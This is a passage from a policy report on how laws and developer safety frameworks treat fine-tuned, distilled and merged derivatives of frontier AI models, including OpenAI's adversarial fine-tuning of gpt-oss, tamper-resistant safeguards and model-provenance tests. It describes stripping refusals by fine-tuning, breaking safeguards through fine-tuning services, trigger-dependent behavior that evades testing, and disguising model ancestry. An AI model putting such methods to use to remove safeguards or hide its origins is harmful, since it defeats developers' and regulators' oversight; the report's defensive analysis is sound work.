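Hochul signed the act on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version became law on March 27, 2026. Cooley reports that it removed the distillation clause and the $100 million minimum, and took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California's law. It also dropped the original act's annual audits and its ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

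Hochul's stated reason, in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This general objection explains why New York would want California's more familiar wording, but it isn't an argument against covering distilled models. New York may have dropped the clause simply because California had no equivalent. When the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a distilled model will be a frontier model only if its own compute total exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

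### Illinois's slightly different wording

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the act counts compute the same way as California's law, including compute used for later fine-tuning.

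Illinois defines a developer slightly differently from California. In the engrossed bill, an earlier version from the Illinois General Assembly, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. The bill omits California's phrase about what "the person has used." This makes it easier to argue in Illinois that someone who trains a derivative inherits the compute of the original run, because the specifications include that run. But the words can also mean that the person's own training must use that much compute, and a law modeled largely on California's probably wasn't meant to cover far more people.

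### Federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, deals more directly with the moment an original developer makes modification possible. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a frontier model with a "substantial modification". The report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, and their results.

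The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples include offering a new way to fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. A company that tested a closed model with its filters may therefore need to assess it again before publishing the weights. This is a sensible time to require an assessment because the developer can still decide not to release them.

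However, neither example triggers a report automatically. The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it requires a new assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, and the rule's effect would depend on them. The criteria could require a developer to fine-tune its own model for dangerous tasks before releasing the weights. The bill itself doesn't require that test, nor does it require the developer to assess derivatives that other people later make.

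The bill also uses "substantial modification" in a second sense. A frontier model's compute total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Here the phrase has to mean further training or something similar, since releasing weights uses almost no compute. The bill's definition of a frontier developer resembles Illinois's, so it is also unclear whether the original model's compute counts toward a modifier's total. The bill's definitions do not mention distillation.

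*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer federal proposals that were under discussion by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

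Their comparison does not discuss fine-tuning, open weights or distillation, and neither does the SAFE AI sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The main provisions would nevertheless raise questions about derivatives:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. For an open-weight model, this could be the regulator's only practical chance to consider modifications, unless modifiers also need approval.
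- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators at the original developer could test how easily its safeguards come off, but they would not see what a modifier does elsewhere.
- The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court would have to decide whether a fine-tuned copy is still the original developer's model.

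### The House chairmen's report on Chinese open-weight models

Some members of Congress have focused on where a parent model comes from. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to the news site The Record. The chairmen called the practice a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to develop more open models.

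A ban based on a model's country of origin would need a rule about derivatives. Cursor built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model but did most of the training itself, so Composer 2 could reasonably count as Chinese or American. If the ban covered every model with a Chinese ancestor, contractors would have to know each model's complete lineage. They could avoid a ban that covered only unmodified models by fine-tuning a model briefly.

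### Applying the texts to B and D

None of the state laws would apply to the invented firms as described so far. Firm A used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one sixteenth of the American threshold, and Firm E used 5 × 10^25, half of it. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would also fall below the thresholds, even counting all of Moonshot's compute, if the earlier estimate of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

To see how these laws and bills treat derivatives of larger models, suppose that A's and E's models each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, while B and D did the same small amounts of training as before.

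| Text | B, which fine-tunes A's model | D, which trains a student on E's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version (vetoed) | B's model is a derivative, and A keeps some duties for it | Not covered |
| SB 53, California | Covered only on the inherited-compute reading | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Not covered, because B has not spent $100 million | Not covered, because the student cost too little and D has not spent $100 million |
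| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Probably the same as in California | Not covered |
| Illinois law | Unclear, with a slightly better case for coverage than in California | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Unclear for B, but A must report on its model when it releases it | Not covered |

B used 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. It would have needed about 71,000 times as much to become a developer under SB 1047, and about 240,000 times as much to qualify under SB 53 if only its own compute counts. If A's compute also counts toward B's total, California would require B to publish a basic report, but would require a risk assessment only if B were also a large frontier developer.

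D is much further from coverage. The compute behind its student totals about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, including the public model it started from and the generation of E's answers. That is less than 1% of the threshold. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, this compute would cost about $1 million, so even New York's original clause would not have covered it. SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because the bill defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and D never had a copy of E's model.

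## What original developers assess before others modify their models

The law rarely requires anyone to test a derivative, so the original developer's checks before release matter a lot. Leading developers describe these checks in safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights, to see how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI published such a test in 2025.

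### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still applies the existing one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if, for example, it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses. It also adapts the tests to the access people will have, and the framework gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose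 weights OpenAI plans to release.

OpenAI may also reassess a previously tested model before releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification similarly and also gives releasing weights and letting customers fine-tune as examples.

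Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, discusses modification mainly as something that could follow theft. Some future models might replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights, but says it can't commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone.

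| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model as a hostile modifier could make it | Yes, including fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | No specific test, but a recommendation about stolen and modified weights |
| New assessment before releasing weights | If earlier reports no longer fit | Not in the main sections |
| New assessment before offering fine-tuning | If earlier reports no longer fit | Not in the main sections |
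| Distillation | Covers models that OpenAI distills itself | Not in the main sections |
| Work after release | Reassesses as methods for drawing out capabilities improve | Reports on the risks of all publicly deployed models every three to six months |

OpenAI and Anthropic say little about distillation here, although both complained about it a great deal in 2026. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model it distills from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Anthropic wants developers to consider the harm people could do through "product surfaces", which could include collecting answers to train a student model. But the measures it lists, such as resistance to jailbreaks, are aimed at people seeking dangerous help directly. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a student model can gain hazardous skill from harmless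 answers.

Google DeepMind, which updated its framework in April 2026, describes protocols for detecting dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". Much of the lifecycle of an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma takes place on other people's computers, so Google would have to find a derivative before it could test it.

Meta's releases in 2026 show why the release of weights needs its own assessment. In April, Meta introduced Muse Spark, which it said it had evaluated extensively under an updated safety framework (Fortune, 2026). In August, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model trained on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. It also announced plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). Tests of Muse Spark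 behind Meta's own filters would reveal little about what people could do with downloaded weights, and tests of Muse Spark can't replace tests of Muse Glimmer.

### Foreseeable modification under the EU Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the EU's Code of Practice, and gives some idea of how the Code might apply to modification. OpenAI says it considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. When it accepts a risk, it records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting it might no longer hold. For an open-weight model, an obvious condition is that somebody fine-tunes it to remove its refusals.

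OpenAI also commits to updating its report on a model covered by the EU Act if its grounds for accepting the risk have weakened, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. OpenAI considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

These commitments would give a regulator good grounds to ask OpenAI what it expected modifiers to do. However, OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning or distillation by outsiders in the document, or promise a particular test for either.

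### How OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for the larger model.

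They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then made modified versions of gpt-oss with three aims:

- one that would stop refusing harmful requests
- one that would also be as capable as possible at biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, with the help of a web browser
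- one that would be as capable as possible at capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

OpenAI didn't release any of these versions. The researchers compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold in both areas. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, and they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

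Removing the refusals was easy, and it cut the refusal rate almost to zero while general capability stayed about the same. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released model would have given a developer a very misleading result.

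| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
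| Average of four tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In exercises on simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Many of the failures came from problems such as poor time management or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

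Wallace and colleagues also considered how far repeated attempts could make up for lack of skill. They estimated that reaching a 75% success rate would take 367 attempts at each professional challenge. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

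The first finding is better evidence because it concerns the model after the kind of improvements an attacker might make. The second compares the released versions of gpt-oss and its rivals, so it doesn't show which would gain most from fine-tuning. The researchers also compared the modified gpt-oss with rivals they hadn't fine-tuned in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those rivals than it was.

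The test has other limits, many of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training dataset was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and the models had fairly basic tools. Most of the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The High threshold was also close, since OpenAI had started treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before. SecureBio provided some outside evidence, but OpenAI designed the main test, interpreted the results and decided whether to release its own model.

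### Which other releases had such tests

Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly describes models from 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. If they are right, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had reported no such tests for the three models that OpenAI used as comparisons. Wallace and colleagues cite Gemma and Llama 3 as examples of releases whose developers estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but people who modify the models can't use those results.

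Outside researchers can do some of this work, as Wei and colleagues did with the DNA model Evo 2. But outsiders usually get the weights only when they are released publicly, so their results come too late to affect the release decision.

Running a worst-case test also takes judgment, because there is no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues point to two toolkits for testing a model under several kinds of tampering, but the results can change with the training data, the settings and the kind of attack. A developer could therefore report a reassuring result because it chose a weak attack. The researchers also warn that the lack of common tests may encourage developers to rely on superficial safeguards.

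### Safeguards that outlast fine-tuning

A worst-case test may eventually show that a model is too dangerous to release. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models could reach the High capability level in OpenAI's framework if progress continues. The framework requires safeguards before such a model is deployed. To show that these will stop malicious users, the company can argue that the model resists attempts to get dangerous help, that monitoring will catch misuse, or that only people it trusts will have access. Once anyone can download the weights, the company can no longer monitor use or restrict access, so it can rely only on resistance built into the model.

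Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive further training. They often measure durability in training steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a batch of examples. The figures below come from research that Casper and colleagues surveyed.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning it withstood |
|---|---|
| Standard safety training and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model | Often undone within dozens of steps |
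| The best tamper-resistant training, when outsiders attacked it | Several hundred steps |
| Removing hazardous material before pre-training | Thousands of steps in some studies |

Tamper-resistant methods often perform much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. Developers may claim that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but another team may then break it with far less training. Methods that withstand more training tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

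Filtering the training data seems more promising because fine-tuning then has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than restore access to it. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents. Five people, including O'Brien and Casper, worked on both the survey and the filtering study, so the study's durability figure isn't the same kind of outside check as the several-hundred-step figure for tamper-resistant training.

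Even needing thousands of fine-tuning steps may not hinder an attacker much. Casper and colleagues note that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and Maiwald and colleagues' fine-tuning of filtered protein models was similarly cheap. Finding suitable data may be the main obstacle, but it is unclear how much that would slow an attacker down.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how much the developer removes. It has worked best on whole scientific fields and less well on narrow topics, toxicity or the tendency to refuse. It is particularly hard to apply to cybersecurity because attacking and defending software require overlapping knowledge.

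OpenAI applied existing filters for hazardous material to gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed, the two models performed about equally well on biology. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. A simpler explanation is that half of a very large collection was still enough to learn from, so the result isn't strong evidence against more thorough filtering.

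A model can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model trained without material on biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Prior knowledge might help a model use such sources, as it might help a person, but the researchers knew of no direct test in large models. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on filtering alone if the model will have web access.

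### Screening customers' fine-tuning jobs

A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model has other protections if fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards. It can check who the customer is, inspect the training data, test the finished model and monitor how people use it.

Inspecting the data is the least reliable of these. Casper and colleagues say that reliably detecting disguised harmful data is an open problem, and cite several studies in which researchers broke models' safeguards through fine-tuning services. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so the company needs to test the finished model too, although testing can miss behavior that depends on a hidden trigger.

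OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly require testing every customer's model. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

The criticism seems fair for closed models. OpenAI still requires its tests to reflect the access that attackers will have, and customers who can fine-tune a model have more access than those who can only prompt it. By that reasoning, OpenAI should fine-tune a model adversarially before letting customers fine-tune it, but the only example it gives of when to do such testing is a release of weights. OpenAI also says that a model it fine-tunes from one below High capability will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to expect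 a significant increase in capability. If that rule covers fine-tuning by customers, the company might overlook a model that has gained no capability but has stopped refusing harmful requests.

Monitoring provides some protection if a harmful fine-tuning job passes screening. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes blocking safeguards and monitoring as part of the company's approach to deployment. A company can keep these controls on a fine-tuned model that it hosts, and can withdraw the model if they fail.

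### Later tools, data and merges

A developer can test only the attacks it can think of and has the resources to run before release. OpenAI's cyber test may have become outdated within a year. Its researchers trained a model on 264 challenges and found little improvement. A year later, Li and colleagues got substantial gains in cybersecurity by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen models on far more data. The projects used different models and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that fine-tuning might add more than the small gain OpenAI found.

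Merging is even harder to anticipate. In the invented chain of firms, A could test for most of what B might do by fine-tuning its own model as aggressively as possible before release. It couldn't test C's merge, because neither of the models C combined existed yet. Casper and colleagues say that most research on resistance to tampering has used fine-tuning attacks, even though merging, distillation and quantization can also weaken a model's safeguards.

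OpenAI responds by treating any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It says it watches for better methods of drawing out capabilities, reassesses its tests as needed and allows a margin of safety. This is a good policy for a closed model, because OpenAI can respond to a worrying new result by strengthening filters or withdrawing the model. With an open-weight model, it can use the same result to warn people and guide the next release, but it can't recall the copies. The margin at release therefore has to allow for several years of better tools and data, and nobody can reliably estimate how large that margin should be.

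Releasing a model in stages gives the developer more evidence before it decides whether to release the weights, which it can't undo. It could start with a small group of testers, or sell fine-tuning through its own service while it keeps the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data in such a trial, because it wants to see what people will try. Customers with bad intentions would then have little reason to hide them. The developer would still learn nothing about tools that don't exist yet, and some attackers would presumably wait for the weights.

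A company can also give users part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. This allows some local use while the company watches for problems, but it slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Researchers don't yet know how hard that would be for large models.

### When "no worse than existing models" is a moving baseline

OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss was that it would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. This is reasonable to consider, because withholding a model does little to stop an attacker if an equally capable one is already available and just as easy to modify.

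This argument becomes a problem when many developers make it in turn. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70% on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 50%. One developer releases a model that scores 54% and argues that four points is a marginal increase. The next developer compares its model with the new best score and releases one at 58%. After five such releases the best open-weight model scores 70%, although each release added only four points.

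Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and say that developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the increase. They also note that scores may miss qualities that make one model more useful to an attacker than another, such as how easy it is to fine-tune.

OpenAI and Anthropic define some of their danger thresholds relative to a fixed past date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. New releases therefore don't change whether a model counts as dangerous. The baseline can still change when a company decides how much protection a dangerous model needs.

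OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is hard to apply to open-weight models, because refusing more often at release offers little extra protection if a few dozen steps of fine-tuning remove both models' refusals.

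Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, developers with weaker protections may set the pace. But it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. These commitments make the argument more visible and somewhat harder to use, but they don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic would have to stop.

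This question will matter more as open-weight models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its closed model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by six to twelve months. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear between March and September 2027. Its developer might find that it scores only a few points above the best open-weight model already available.

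## Model hubs and the tracing of a model's origins

People tracing an open-weight model's origins usually start with its page on a model hub. The uploader writes most of that page, and much of it is optional. Tests can identify many relationships between models without the uploader's help, especially when the weights are public. But these tests show only where a model came from, not whether it is safe, and uploading a model to the largest hub doesn't involve a safety test.

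### What an uploader has to declare

In the hypothetical chain, the hobbyist C averages the weights of two fine-tunes of A's model and uploads the result. On Hugging Face, C can add a model card, but Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

Someone who uploads a derived model to Hugging Face can name its parent models in a field called "base_model". Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* tells people who merge models to list all the parents there. If the uploader doesn't state the relationship, the site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. It then shows the parents on the model's page and lets visitors find other models derived from them. Hugging Face also suggests putting quantized copies on separate pages and linking them to the original through the same field.

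C can leave the field blank, name only one parent, or name A's model instead of the two fine-tunes. C may not know the full history if the people who made the fine-tunes didn't record it. Hugging Face's staff sometimes fill such gaps. In *Add base_model metadata*, for example, the employee davanstrien proposed adding the parent to someone else's model page, and the uploader accepted.

Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and file types that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. These scans protect the downloader's computer, but they don't test how the model responds to requests, so they can't detect whether it has stopped refusing harmful ones.

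Uploaders can "gate" a model so that people must share contact details or get approval before they download it. A gate doesn't extend to derivatives, so someone who downloads a gated model and fine-tunes it can upload the result without one. Uploaders can also tag a model so that the site displays a warning that it isn't for all audiences, according to the Hugging Face rules quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face model card guidelines*. Visitors can report a model, and Hugging Face can restrict or remove it.

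In an example from the European Commission's guidance, a developer who uploads a general-purpose model to a repository hosted by another company is the model's provider. The host therefore has no provider's duties for that model. Most modifiers have none either, because their modifications fall below the one-third threshold.

### Other hubs, and two cases of removal

OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes a similar system on another hub. It shows a base model together with its fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies.

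Civitai specializes in image generators, and many of its uploads are small adapters that teach a popular base model a particular style or subject. Its moderation therefore deals mostly with the kinds of images a model is meant to produce. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to depict real people. Some users then moved such models to Hugging Face.

In a well-known case from June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, uploaded a model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had made it by fine-tuning the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere.

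In both cases, the uploaders were open about what the models were for, so moderators could recognize the problem from the description. When a company accidentally publishes a fine-tune with weak refusals, the description doesn't reveal the problem. It may present the model as a harmless customer-service model, and the company may believe that it is.

### How complete the records are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives the best overall picture of the records on Hugging Face. Of the 1.86 million models it covers, 67% had a model card, and the median card was about 238 words long. The study also compared licenses across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. Since merges are rare and most children have one parent, this number of pairs suggests that at least 17% of the models had a declared parent. The true share of derivatives is probably higher, but a blank field can mean either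 that a model has no parent or that its uploader didn't name one.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier study, reached a similar figure by a different method. It covered more than 800,000 models and used Llama 3 to read their cards. About 60% had no card or an uninformative one. Many of the rest named only the original base model and left out the steps in between. The researchers checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, or at most a fifth of all the models.

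A model's family tree can be many layers deep. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* mapped it. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. Small gaps in the records add up over several generations. If each uploader had an 80% chance of naming the parent correctly, a chain of four links would be complete only 41% of the time.

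On average, a parent model's card is also about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. A short card could be adequate if it linked to a thorough one and explained what had changed. But about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", which the researchers attribute to fine-tuning software. Such software can record training settings, but it can't report whether the model still refuses dangerous requests unless someone tests it.

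Other research suggests that the records are poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. That figure covers several fields, so it doesn't mean that 96% of the stated parents were wrong. The paper also cites a finding that fewer than 10% of models come with ethical information. But *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a comparison in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded, so the typical download may have a better card than the typical model.

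There is much less information about safeguards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* tracks how licenses, languages and tasks change from parent to child, but not how refusals change. Some uploaders put words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name to advertise that they have removed its safeguards. A hub could roughly count these models by searching for such words, but the search would miss models that lost their refusals by accident.

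### Comparing two models' weights

If the weights of two models are public, a tester can check whether the models are related without relying on their hub pages. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this using the order of the units within a layer. That order is arbitrary, which is also why merging needs a common ancestor. Each model's order comes from the random numbers it starts with, and fine-tuning mostly preserves it.

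The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If the models share an ancestor, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Under the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights, every order of pairing is equally likely. For a layer with five units, the chance of all five pairing in the right order would be 1 in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, so a mostly correct order is overwhelming evidence that the models are related.

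Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same layout as Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.) One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number originally used to train Llama 2. A modifier could therefore exceed the EU's one-third threshold and still leave the model's ancestry easy to detect.

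Someone who wanted to hide a model's origins could shuffle its units without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which pairs the units in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree, because shuffling should affect both in the same way. This test has no exact guarantee about errors, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were consistent with its being accurate. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. They also used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were the starting point for layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

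Averaging keeps the units in order, so this approach should also recognize C's merge as a descendant of A's model. It won't detect distillation, because Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights, even when the student learned entirely from the teacher's answers. The test could link D's student to the public model that D started with, but not to E's model.

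Knowing that two models are related doesn't reveal which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the order by using a third related model, called a witness. Suppose two fine-tunes have moved the same distance from their base in unrelated directions. The directions from the base to the two fine-tunes are at right angles. The directions from one fine-tune to the base and to the other fine-tune are only 45 degrees apart, because the direction to the other fine-tune leads partly back toward the base. The parent is therefore the model from which the directions to the other two are further apart.

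With one witness, the method picked the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions, across 16 families with 160 fine-tuned descendants. It was less accurate (82.4%) at telling a parent and child from two siblings. The researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face's pages, so some apparent errors could be mistakes in those pages.

### Testing a model whose weights are hidden

A firm may fine-tune an open-weight model and offer the result only through an API. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test for this situation that compares the models' answers. Suppose A suspects that a company's chatbot is a fine-tune of A's model. A would proceed as follows:

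1. Choose random prompts that have no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it the same way.
2. Send the prompts to the chatbot, to A's model and to several control models that are known not to be the chatbot's ancestors. Record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the chatbot agrees with A's model, and how often it agrees with each control.
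4. For each control, set up the null hypothesis that the chatbot agrees with A's model no more often than with that control, and calculate a p-value.
5. Conclude that the chatbot is derived from A's model only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control.

Each extra comparison is another chance of error, so the test uses the Holm-Bonferroni method, which sets stricter limits for the smaller p-values. With three controls and an overall error level of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05.

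In the invented results below, A used 1,000 prompts and the chatbot agreed with A's model on 400 of them.

| Control model | Agreements with the chatbot | p-value | Limit | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 290 | 0.0000001 | 0.017 | Rejected |
| Y | 310 | 0.00001 | 0.025 | Rejected |
| Z | 370 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Not rejected |

A can't conclude that the chatbot came from A's model, because the chatbot's rate of agreement with Z is too close to its rate of agreement with A's model. If A used 4,000 prompts and found the same rates, the p-value for Z would fall to about 0.003, and A could reject all three null hypotheses.

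Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Of the models the test flagged, 90–95% were derivatives (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the derivatives in the sample (its recall).

The 5% error level covers only errors due to chance. Two medical models may agree unusually often because their developers used similar data, even though neither came from the other. Controls that are too unlike the suspect model make ordinary agreement look suspicious, and a control that is secretly related to the candidate parent can hide a real connection.

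Li and colleagues ran the same test on the models in their own study and got better results, with a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%. They had 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones, so the test must have found 146 derivatives, missed 14 and raised one false alarm. At that false-alarm rate, a hub that compared 1.86 million models with a single base would still get about 775 false alarms. One error is also too few to estimate the rate reliably. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) reports a different test that made no false detections among ten unrelated models, but so small a sample is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 26%.

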